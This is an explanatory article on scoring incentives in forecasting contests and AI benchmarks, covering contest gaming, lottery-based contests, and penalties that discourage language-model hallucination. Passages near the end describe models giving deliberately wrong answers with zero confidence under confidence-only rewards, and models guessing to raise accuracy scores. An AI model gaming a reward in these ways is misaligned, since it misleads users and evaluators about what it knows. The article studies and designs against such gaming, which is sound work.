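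With more rivals, a forecaster aims to stand apart from them, and an extreme forecast may not do that. If nine rivals all report 100% and Ana does too, all ten tie whatever happens, and she has a 10% chance of winning. If she reports anything lower, she wins alone if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance.

The same logic applies to forecasts of quantities. Witkowski and colleagues consider three people forecasting a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three give the honest mean of 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them shifts her forecast very slightly below 0.5, she wins nearly half the time, because her forecast is the closest for almost every number below 0.5. If she forecast 0 instead, she would win only a quarter of the time.

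Exaggerated contest forecasts may not always harm the people who use them. Lichtendahl and co-authors found in 2013 that, in one common model of what forecasters know, a simple average of contest forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues reply that the best methods of combining forecasts already do better than simple averaging and can make good use of honest reports. An organizer can also sharpen the combined forecast after collecting the individual ones, and choose by how much.

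### Contestants who played to win

Some winners have described doing this. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, runs an annual competition to predict the American college basketball tournament. Contestants submit a probability for every possible pairing of teams. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, the places that won prizes. Each contestant could submit two entries, so they could also back opposite results of the same game.

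Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a contest on the events of 2022, in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 yes/no questions. The blogger Scott Alexander, who ran the contest with two statisticians, published a fuller account in Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022*. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, who worked on forecasting at Amazon, estimated his chance of winning as the probability that his predictions were accurate divided by the number of competitors with similar predictions. In the example of Ana and her nine rivals, his formula also favours giving a different forecast from the rivals, because 80% divided by ten is less than 20% divided by one.

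Kupyn thought the other entrants were underestimating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine. He also expected an invasion to affect inflation and asset prices, which other questions covered. He therefore gave higher probabilities on those questions than he would have given on each one alone, reasoning that "last place was no worse than second". He thought he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

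The contest used the log score, and its entry form said entrants had no strategic reason to be dishonest. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, wrote on his entry that this was false. He cared only about his chance of doing very well, so he was deliberately overconfident and accepted a slightly worse expected score. He added that he would have been honest if Alexander had asked for honesty, but Alexander had promised the winner eternal glory. For some contestants, a plain request for honesty may work better than an incorrect claim about the incentives.

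These accounts come from people near the top of the leaderboard. Nobody had reason to interview contestants who gambled and lost, so an organizer can't use the accounts to estimate how common the practice is or how often it works.

Simulations give a better idea of how large the incentive is. Sempere and Lawsen modelled a tournament with 31 entrants and five questions about quantities, scored by the rule Metaculus used in 2021, when its tournaments paid the top few places. One entrant knew the true probability distribution for every question. When it reported those distributions honestly, it finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time, compared with about 10% for an entrant picked at random. Distorting its forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%.

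The pair found these figures by trying many distortions, simulating 5,000 tournaments for each, and keeping the best. Some of the gain is therefore probably luck, though a rise of almost four percentage points is about five times the likely sampling error. The stronger finding may be that perfect knowledge helped so little over five questions.

A second simulation had 35 entrants forecast ten yes/no questions. Ten entrants were skilled and honest. Another five were equally skilled, but on the question where their forecast was closest to 50%, they reported either 0% or 100% at random. These five finished in the top five more often than anyone else. Ten unskilled entrants, whose errors were up to four times as large on a logarithmic scale, also finished there more often than the skilled and honest ones.

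Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an extreme forecast can improve an entrant's chance of a prize while worsening its expected score. On a question with even odds, an honest report of 50% always scores 0.25. A report of 100% scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so its expected score is 0.50. But half the time the entrant beats every honest rival by 0.25, and if only the top places win prizes, finishing last is no worse than finishing tenth.

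A forecaster's impatience can also distort a forecast. In 2021, CSET-Foretell, a platform for geopolitical forecasts, asked whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against one of three technology companies by January 2025. One of its top forecasters commented that a "yes" would bring him a lot of points, but a "no" was years away and he probably wouldn't care about his score by then. If a forecaster values points from a late "no" half as much as points from an early "yes", his best report doubles the honest odds, so a belief of 10% becomes a report of 18%.

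### Betting on a shared cause

Kupyn's bet succeeded on several questions at once because one event affected them all. Paleka and colleagues argue that tests of AI forecasters can reward the same kind of bet. For example, a system with information up to September 2024 might have to answer questions about American politics and the economy in 2025, such as whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest system estimates the probability of each answer under each possible winner, then averages the two, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. To have the best chance of topping the leaderboard, a system should instead pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain.

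Their worked example replaces the election with a hidden coin. If it lands heads, every question has a two-thirds chance of "yes". If it lands tails, every question has a one-third chance. One forecaster always reports 67%, another always reports 33%, and the honest one always reports 50%, because it doesn't know how the coin landed. These are the expected log scores per question, where higher is better:

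| Report | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score, but whichever way the coin lands, one of the gamblers has a better expected score. With ten questions, the honest forecaster wins only if exactly five answers are "yes", which has a probability of 14%. With 100 questions, it wins if between 42 and 58 answers are "yes", which has a probability of about 4%. As the number of questions grows, the result depends less on luck within each question and more on the hidden coin, so honesty becomes a worse strategy for winning.

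Leaderboards can reward overconfidence even if nobody intends it. If developers test many models and each leans towards a different view of an election, the top model will probably be one that happened to lean the right way. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse. The leading model's score overstates its ability, and the model may have come first because it was overconfident. They say it is unclear whether current language models make consistent bets of this kind, since the models' forecasts on related questions are often inconsistent with each other.

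Luck inflates the top score even among equally good models. Suppose 100 models each have a true expected Brier score of 0.20, and chance makes their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best measured score will average about 0.175. Now suppose half of the models gamble, which worsens their expected score to 0.21 and raises their standard deviation to 0.03. On average, the best honest model will score about 0.178 and the best gambler about 0.143. A gambler will almost always come first, but a developer who adopts it can expect a score of 0.21 on new questions.

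Astral Codex Ten also allows for luck in Kupyn's result. Kupyn's score beat the prediction markets, which had beaten 506 of the 508 entrants, but Alexander points out that with 508 entries there were many chances for one to beat the markets by coincidence. He concludes that the result took both luck and extraordinary skill.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that any one election is a hidden cause in only one of them. In the coin example, suppose each period has its own coin and enough questions for luck on individual questions to average out. A gambler that guesses each coin then beats the honest forecaster over five periods only if it guesses at least four coins correctly, which has a 19% chance of happening. Over ten periods, it needs at least eight correct guesses, and the chance falls to about 5%. Among many gamblers, one could still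 guess well every time. An evaluator can check for this by testing the leading system again on a new period and publishing the second result.

### Do more questions restore honesty?

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) found in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that gaming can matter even when a contest has many questions and the events are independent. They were testing the claim that gaming matters only when there are few questions, which contest organizers often make and which also appears in the research literature, including a 2019 paper by Aldous on prediction tournaments.

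Suppose each event has either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening. One forecaster knows which chance each event has. Her rivals know only that the two are equally common, so they report 50% for everything. If she honestly reports 90% for the more likely outcome each time, she beats her rivals' Brier score when that outcome happens in more than 70% of the events. If she hedges by reporting 70%, she beats them when it happens in more than 60%.

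Hedging never makes her lose a contest she would have won honestly, because honest forecasts win only if at least 70% of the events are hits, and the hedged forecasts also win in that case. If between 60% and 70% are hits, hedging turns a loss into a win. This argument holds for any number of events. Monroe and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the rivals may also depart slightly from their beliefs. With at least 32 events, the leader does better by moving every report from 90% to 70% than with any set of reports that stays within about four percentage points of her beliefs on average, so the contest has no stable outcome in which everyone is nearly honest.

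How much the leader gains is a separate matter. With 32 events, honest reports lose about one time in 1,200 and hedged reports about one time in 180,000. She has a reason to hedge, but it is worth less than a tenth of a percentage point. The gain is much larger when her lead is less secure. The next table supposes that she has a 70% chance of being right about each event and faces one rival who always reports 50%:

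| Events | Chance of winning, reporting 70% | Chance of winning, reporting 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 75% | 85% |
| 100 | 98% | 99.9% |

Forecasters who are ahead hedge and those who are behind extremize because good and bad luck of the same size change their chances of winning by different amounts. If the gap between two forecasters' total scores follows a bell curve, a forecaster whose expected lead is two standard deviations of that gap wins 98% of the time. One more standard deviation would raise this to 99.9%, but losing one would lower it to 84%. Extra variation would therefore hurt her chances far more than it could help them, so she hedges. A forecaster two standard deviations behind wins only 2% of the time, but one standard deviation of good luck would raise this to 16%, so he extremizes. When two forecasters are level, good and bad luck of the same size change the chance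 of winning by the same amount.

When two forecasters are nearly level, each one's chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with their score, which is the condition under which a proper score rewards honesty. Monroe and colleagues use this to prove that both forecasters will report probabilities close to their beliefs on every question if each is sufficiently uncertain about the other's reports and the outcomes, and if each thinks their own chance of winning is between roughly 20% and 80%. The theorem's upper limit on the distance between report and belief shrinks with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes 16 times as many events.

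These conditions are hard to meet together. The theorem requires the gap between the total scores to have a standard deviation above 4. If the gap on a single question typically has a standard deviation of 0.15, this takes about 710 independent questions. But over 710 questions, a forecaster whose average Brier score is 0.02 better than her rival's has an expected lead of 14, or three and a half standard deviations, so she is almost certain to win. To keep her chance of winning below 80%, the difference in average score would have to be less than 0.005. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so forecasters may also be nearly honest in shorter contests. Still, adding questions helps only as long as the leading forecasters are very closely matched.

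The theorem doesn't cover contests with a group of strong forecasters at the top, as real contests usually have. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that these forecasters will extremize. Each has to beat the highest score among all the others, which is harder than beating any one rival, so even an excellent forecaster is in the position of someone who is behind. This fits the accounts of Landgraf and Kupyn, and a larger simulation by Sempere and Lawsen with 30 questions and 100 entrants. In that simulation, an entrant who knew the true distributions reached the top five about 10% of the time, compared with about 15% for entrants whose forecasts were slightly off-centre.

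An organizer can weaken both incentives by hiding the standings during the contest, since forecasters will know less about whether they are ahead or behind. Monroe and colleagues recommend this for machine-learning contests, where organizers already restrict leaderboards to stop entrants from learning too much about the test data. They also conjecture that one of the best forecasters will usually win a long contest, even if everyone's reports are distorted. That may be enough if the organizer only wants to hire the winner, but the distortion is still a problem if the organizer wants to use the forecasts.

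### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can't make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. With one yes/no question and the rivals' reports held fixed, a contestant's report can lead to only four results: she wins whatever happens, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it doesn't, or never wins. Since she can choose from infinitely many reports, many of them must lead to the same result and give her the same chance of winning. An honest report therefore can't always be better than every alternative. Adding questions increases the number of possible results, but the number stays finite.

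Randomness gets around this, because a chance of winning can take any value between 0 and 100%. The Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition, or ELF, works like this for n forecasters and one event:

1. Give each forecaster a score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score.
2. Start each forecaster with a 1/n chance of the prize.
3. Subtract the average score of the other forecasters from the forecaster's own score, divide the difference by n, and add it to the starting chance.
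4. Draw the winner at random using these chances, which always add up to 100%.

For Ana and Ben, with honest reports of 80% and 90%, the calculation is as follows:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's score | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Ben's score | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Ana's chance of the prize | 48.5% | 58.5% |
| Ben's chance of the prize | 51.5% | 41.5% |

Ana believes the event has an 80% chance. If she reports 80%, she puts her chance of the prize at 0.8 × 48.5% + 0.2 × 58.5% = 50.5%. If she reports 95% instead, it falls to 49.4%, and if she reports 100%, it falls to 48.5%. In general, reporting r when she believes p lowers her chance by (r − p)²/n, the usual Brier penalty divided by the number of contestants. When the better score always won, raising her report from 80% to 95% increased her chance from 20% to 80%.

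The subtraction in the third step is essential. If the organizer instead divided each score by the total of all the scores, the chances would also add up to 100%, but the divisor would depend on the outcome. Skill scores calculated question by question have the same flaw, which biases reports towards the less likely outcome. Subtracting the rivals' scores is safe because Ana's report doesn't affect them. She should be honest even if she thinks that Ben knows more than she does.

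When there are several events, ELF averages each forecaster's chances of winning across them and draws one winner, which is equivalent to picking one event at random and holding the lottery on that event alone. Betting on a shared cause then gains a forecaster nothing, because being right on many questions together raises the chance of winning no more than being right on the same number separately. In the hidden-coin example, each gambler would be less likely to win than the honest forecaster.

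However, ELF often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. Against a rival who always reports 50%, a forecaster who is certain and right about every event wins only 62.5% of the time, whether there are ten events or ten thousand. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster would have at most a 0.4% chance in a contest with 508 entrants. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no contest in which honest reporting is the best strategy can pick the better forecaster more reliably than ELF. They also show that no such contest can reliably favour the forecaster with the better log score, because that score has no lower limit.

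Their second method, I-ELF, recovers much of the lost accuracy when the events are independent. It holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. Ana's report on one event affects only that event's lottery, and winning a lottery can never hurt her, so she does best to report honestly, which maximizes her chance in each. The perfect forecaster who faces a rival at 50% now wins the prize 78% of the time with ten events and 99.5% of the time with 100. Organizers can also rank everyone by lotteries won. They should draw the lotteries only after all the forecasts are in, because a contestant who knew she was behind would again have a reason to gamble.

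Realistic differences in skill are much smaller. If one forecaster's average Brier score is 0.02 better than another's, she wins each lottery with a probability of 51%. I-ELF, which ensures that both stay honest, needs around 6,800 questions for the better forecaster to win the prize 95% of the time. Comparing their total scores would need about 150, but only if both stay honest without that safeguard and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15.

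I-ELF also no longer guarantees that honest reports are best if contestants think the events are related, because a bet on a shared cause can win many lotteries at once. An organizer could group related questions, average each contestant's chances of winning within each group as ELF does, and draw one winner per group. Honest reports are then best if the groups are independent, but the contest has fewer lotteries to identify the better forecaster.

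Organizers who don't need a single winner can skip the draw and use the ELF chances as shares of the prize money. If the event happens, Ana then receives 48.5% of the pool and Ben 51.5%. Honest reports maximize each forecaster's expected payment, and no one loses out through an unlucky draw. But the payments differ very little, and Witkowski and colleagues point out that one big prize attracts publicity, as Netflix found when it offered $1 million for a better way to predict film ratings, and saves the cost of many small transfers.

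### Leaderboards without prizes

A lottery controls only the rewards the organizer hands out. Sempere and Lawsen warn that if the reputation gained from ranking first is worth more to a forecaster than the prize money, the forecaster again has an incentive to extremize. For example, the label "superforecaster", which Good Judgment gives to roughly the top 2% of its forecasters, carries prestige and can help a career. Forecasters can also enter many contests and publicize only the ones that went well. Keeping winners anonymous would remove the reputational reward, though organizers might then have to offer more money.

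Public tests of AI systems can hardly keep the systems anonymous, because their purpose is to tell people which systems forecast well. Metaculus's skill score for AI models shows how far apart two models are as well as which one comes first, but a developer that wants to advertise first place may still prefer to gamble on a top score rather than aim for a slightly better average score. The evaluator can make a lucky first place less valuable by publishing the uncertainty in each score and treating systems as tied when the data don't show which is better.

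The evaluator also needs to limit the number of entries. In the example with the hidden coin and 100 questions, a developer that enters one gambler for heads and another for tails will have the top-scoring system about 96% of the time, without knowing anything about the coin. The evaluator can prevent this by accepting only one system from each developer, or by publishing each developer's average score alongside its best score.

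## Language models graded on right answers and stated confidence

Most tests of language models use questions with known answers, such as the date of a treaty or the solution to an equation, and do not collect probabilities. They report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and count "I don't know" as wrong. Because only correct answers earn points, an unsure model has no incentive to express doubt. Counting missing answers against the forecaster is a good policy for probability forecasts, where it discourages skipping the hard questions.

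### Why guessing pays

Let π be the probability that the model's best answer is right, given the information it has. If a right answer earns one point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns nothing, answering has an expected score of π and is better than "I don't know" whenever π is above zero. Under this rule, a model with no information about someone's birthday should still name a day, because it will be right about once in 365 tries.

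Suppose two models answer the same 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time. The second model gets four of these right on average, so its expected accuracy is 64%, compared with 60% for the first, even though it also gives an average of 36 false answers and the first gives none.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of grading helps explain why language models still "hallucinate", or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

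Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They show that any such model can also be used to classify statements as true or false, and that it will generate false statements at a rate at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. A classifier can learn spelling or grammar, which follow patterns, but it can't work out a birthday it has never seen. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no mistakes.

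Later stages of training could teach the model to admit ignorance, and several techniques reduce hallucination. But developers choose their data and methods partly by benchmark scores, and a technique that replaces guesses with "I don't know" tends to lower accuracy. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions an admission of ignorance may still score below a passable answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues conclude that publishing more hallucination tests will achieve little while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

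The theory makes a strong case that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much the incentive contributes to current models' guessing, since developers may have other reasons to avoid models that often refuse to answer. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, points out in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model that answers "I don't know" to every question isn't very useful.

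### Charging for wrong answers

The standard repair is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" scores zero, the expected score from answering is

π − L(1 − π)

This is positive exactly when π is above L/(1 + L). A designer who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t should therefore set

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is one point for a threshold of 50%, three points for 75% and nine points for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as two points, which would give a threshold of 67%.) The evaluator can create the same incentive by giving t points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the scores are 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.75 from each and multiplying by four gives 1, 0 and −3,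 which are the scores under the three-point penalty.

Human exams have used penalties of this kind, including Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal that evaluators should state the threshold and the penalty in each question, including in the benchmarks that developers already care about. Without that information, a model can't adjust its answers to the penalty, so a model tuned to one penalty will do badly under another. When each question includes its threshold, the same model can do best at every threshold by answering freely at 0% and cautiously at 90%.

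Like an accuracy score, a test with a single threshold reveals little about the model's confidence. An answer shows only that the model judged π to be above t. The evaluator can learn more by asking the same questions at several thresholds and checking how the model's accuracy and error rate change.

### What four models did

In a later version of the work, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of grading would lead a developer to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it submits the first, and otherwise it abstains.

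The experiment used four leading models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, the models saw only the question. In another, the prompt also included the scoring rule, which was equivalent to a one-point penalty for a wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Accuracy with the remedy | Score, one-point penalty stated | Score with the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
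| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who selects on accuracy would reject the remedy for all four models, but one who selects on the penalized score would adopt it for all four. In the published scores, the remedy lowered GPT-5's share of right answers from 49% to 42% and its share of wrong answers from 44% to 14%. Accuracy grading counts only the fall in right answers. If a right answer earns one point, the remedy is worthwhile for GPT-5 when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of a point. The break-even penalty was highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at just over half a point.

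Most of this benefit comes from the penalty itself. When the evaluators applied the one-point penalty without telling the models, the remedy still improved every score. Telling the models about the penalty also changed their behaviour. Without the remedy, this raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, but Gemini 3 Pro's only from 0.43 to 0.46.

All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of three and nine points, each scored below zero without the remedy, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A model with accurate estimates of its chances of being right would never have a negative expected score, because it would abstain whenever answering had a negative expected value. Kalai and colleagues read the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence.

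*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) separates two possible causes of such losses. A model may estimate its chance of being right poorly, or it may estimate it well and fail to act on the estimate. In the evaluation, the model states its confidence and decides whether to answer or abstain, but it isn't told the confidence threshold that the penalty implies. Models scored lower than they would have if they had applied the right threshold to their stated confidence. Some of the loss therefore comes from the decision, and an evaluator could recover that part by collecting the confidence and applying the threshold in software.

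### Where penalties fall short

A penalty for wrong answers discourages a model only from giving answers it has some reason to doubt. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers are not always random guesses, since models also repeat common human misconceptions. If a model is 99% confident in a popular myth, a nine-point penalty gives it no reason to abstain.

The same work points out that a test that looks for an exact match may mark a valid answer as wrong because the answer key doesn't list that wording. This matters far more once wrong answers cost points. If the key rejects a fraction e of right answers, the model's chance of getting credit is π(1 − e), and it should answer only if

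π > t/(1 − e)

If the answer key rejects one right answer in ten, a stated threshold of 75% becomes an effective threshold of 83%. At a stated threshold of 90%, even a model that is certain gains nothing by answering. Many benchmarks use another language model as the grader, which can also accept wrong answers. If it accepts 10% of them, a stated threshold of 50% becomes an effective threshold of 44%. Before setting a high penalty, an evaluator should have people check samples of both the answers marked wrong and those marked right.

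The evaluator also has to decide what counts as abstaining. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a second language model to sort responses into answers, abstentions and claims that the question is unanswerable. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model being tested replies that nobody could know, it has made a false claim, and a grader that treats the reply as an abstention will not penalize it.

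Stating the penalty makes the test fairer but less like ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A biography with one wrong date is better than one that invents a career, and "I would guess 1912" is more informative than a refusal. A company choosing a medical assistant may want to test models with the penalty hidden, to measure how cautious they are by default, and with it stated, to measure whether they can adjust.

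### Benchmarks that deduct points

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions across 42 topics and deducts points for wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy yet measured on the test, at 57%. Its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

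GPT-5.5's 86% rate applies to the 43% of questions it failed to answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions and abstained on 6%. Its score would be about 0.20 with a one-point penalty for wrong answers and about −0.54 with a three-point penalty. Under the one-point penalty, Claude Opus 4.7 would score higher than GPT-5.5 if it answered more than about 41% of the questions correctly.

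These results fit the argument that models have learned to guess, but the hallucination rate would also make a bad target, because a model can lower it by abstaining on questions it could answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is the 10 wrong answers divided by the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If it also abstains on 25 of the questions it got right, the rate falls to 10/75, or 13%. Its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers would fall from 40 points to 15.

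Requiring a minimum accuracy is one way to exclude models that refuse too much. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a November 2026 result from a later version of the benchmark. Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Like a threshold bonus, this cut-off rewards a model at 44% for guessing until it qualifies, while a model well above 45% can lower its rate by refusing questions it could answer. Ranking models by points, with a fixed penalty, avoids both problems.

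*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a four-point penalty to wrong answers from products that look up documents before answering, which implies that a product should answer only when its confidence is at least 80%. The evaluators did not tell the vendors about the penalty, because they wanted to measure how often each product abstains in the form customers receive. The result therefore depends partly on whether the vendor happened to have the same threshold in mind. Publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions lets each customer apply a different penalty, but it doesn't show how the product would behave if it were told the penalty.

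### Asking for a confidence

An evaluator can ask a model for an answer and a confidence q, its stated probability that the answer is right, instead of making it choose between answering and abstaining. The user can then apply whatever confidence threshold suits the decision. But because the model chooses both the answer and q, a scoring rule that makes it report one honestly can distort the other.

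Suppose the evaluator scores only the confidence, using the Brier score. For any answer, the model does best by stating a confidence q equal to π, the probability it assigns to that answer being right. Its expected penalty is then π(1 − π), which is zero if the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model that thinks its best answer has a 70% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.21 if it gives that answer and states 70% confidence. If it writes nonsense and states 0% confidence, the penalty is zero. Expected calibration error has the same weakness, since the model chooses which answer the evaluator will check.

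The remedy is to add a point for a right answer. Let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

a − (q − a)²

and its expected value is

π − (q − π)² − π(1 − π) = π² − (q − π)²

For any answer, honest confidence makes the second term zero and leaves an expected reward of π². This rises with π, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. An answer with a 70% chance of being right now has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with zero for deliberate nonsense.

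The bonus for a right answer has to be large enough. If it were only half a point, the expected reward with honest confidence would be π² − π/2, which is negative for any π between 0 and 50%. The model would then do better to give a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than a 50% chance of being right.

The log score causes the same trouble even with a full point for correctness. With honest confidence and natural logarithms, the expected reward is

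π + π log π + (1 − π) log(1 − π)

which is negative until π reaches about 65%. The next table compares the three rewards for a model that always states its honest confidence.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score only | One point plus Brier score | One point plus log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
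| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the log score, a larger bonus for right answers shrinks the range in which deliberate errors score better than honest attempts, but no finite bonus eliminates it. Even with a five-point bonus, a nonsense answer has a higher expected score than an honest attempt with less than about a 1.8% chance of being right. The expected log score falls infinitely steeply as π begins to rise from zero, so a small enough increase always lowers it by more than the bonus adds. If the evaluator limits stated confidence to between 1% and 99%, the slope is limited too, and a bonus of about 4.6 points is enough to make deliberate errors unprofitable.

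There is a close link between the joint Brier reward and the thresholds in the previous tests. Suppose the evaluator grades the same answer at every threshold from 0 to 100%, giving one point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. A model that answers whenever q is above t gets an average score of

½ + ½ × (a − (q − a)²)

This is the joint reward, apart from the constants, so training a model on it amounts to preparing it for users whose thresholds are spread evenly over the whole scale. This is also why the model never needs to say "I don't know", because it can always give its best guess, state a low confidence, and let each user decide whether that is good enough.

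The joint reward provides little incentive to improve answers to hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875. With a reward for accuracy alone, each improvement would add 0.05.

### Training on the joint reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They prove that the reward favours giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating confidence honestly. The same holds for any bounded proper scoring rule if the bonus for correctness is large enough. They warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only the confidence, could lead larger models to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence.

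The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions, one paragraph from another third, and neither from the rest. The model reasoned about the question and gave an answer, then analysed its own uncertainty and stated a confidence. The researchers compared this trained model with the untrained model and with a version rewarded only for correctness, and tested all three on six other sets of questions. They also trained a separate full language model as a classifier to estimate whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right.

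| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA Brier score | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests | Brier score on other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
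| Joint reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness was wrong 37% of the time on HotpotQA, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with the same error rate would get these scores if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. The joint reward reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

That fall in ECE overstates what the model learned about individual answers. If it had stated 62% every time, its ECE would have been close to zero and its Brier score about 0.235, so its actual Brier score of 0.21 is only a modest improvement on a constant forecast. Another published measure is consistent with this. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model was more confident in the right one 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for the correctness-trained model, which is no better than chance.

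Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from the extra reasoning. When Damani and colleagues told the jointly trained model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and it used fewer than half as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Asking the correctness-trained model to do the same analysis improved its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The stated confidences were also useful when the model answered a question several times, because weighting each answer by its confidence gave better results than a simple majority vote.

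A second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, was less favourable to the joint reward. Accuracy was almost the same with either reward, at 72.7% and 72.9%, and the joint reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. But the separate classifier matched that ECE and had a better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.17. The group also showed the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before the main training. This improved the Brier score to 0.14 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The group suspects that the model lost some of its earlier abilities.

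Even after joint training on HotpotQA, the model's ECE on unfamiliar tests was high, at 0.21. Its confidences on those tests were also inconsistent, often adding up to more than 100% across different answers to a question with only one right answer. The experiments can't show whether a much larger model would respond to the reward in the same way, and Damani and colleagues expect larger models to be the ones that exploit a badly designed reward.

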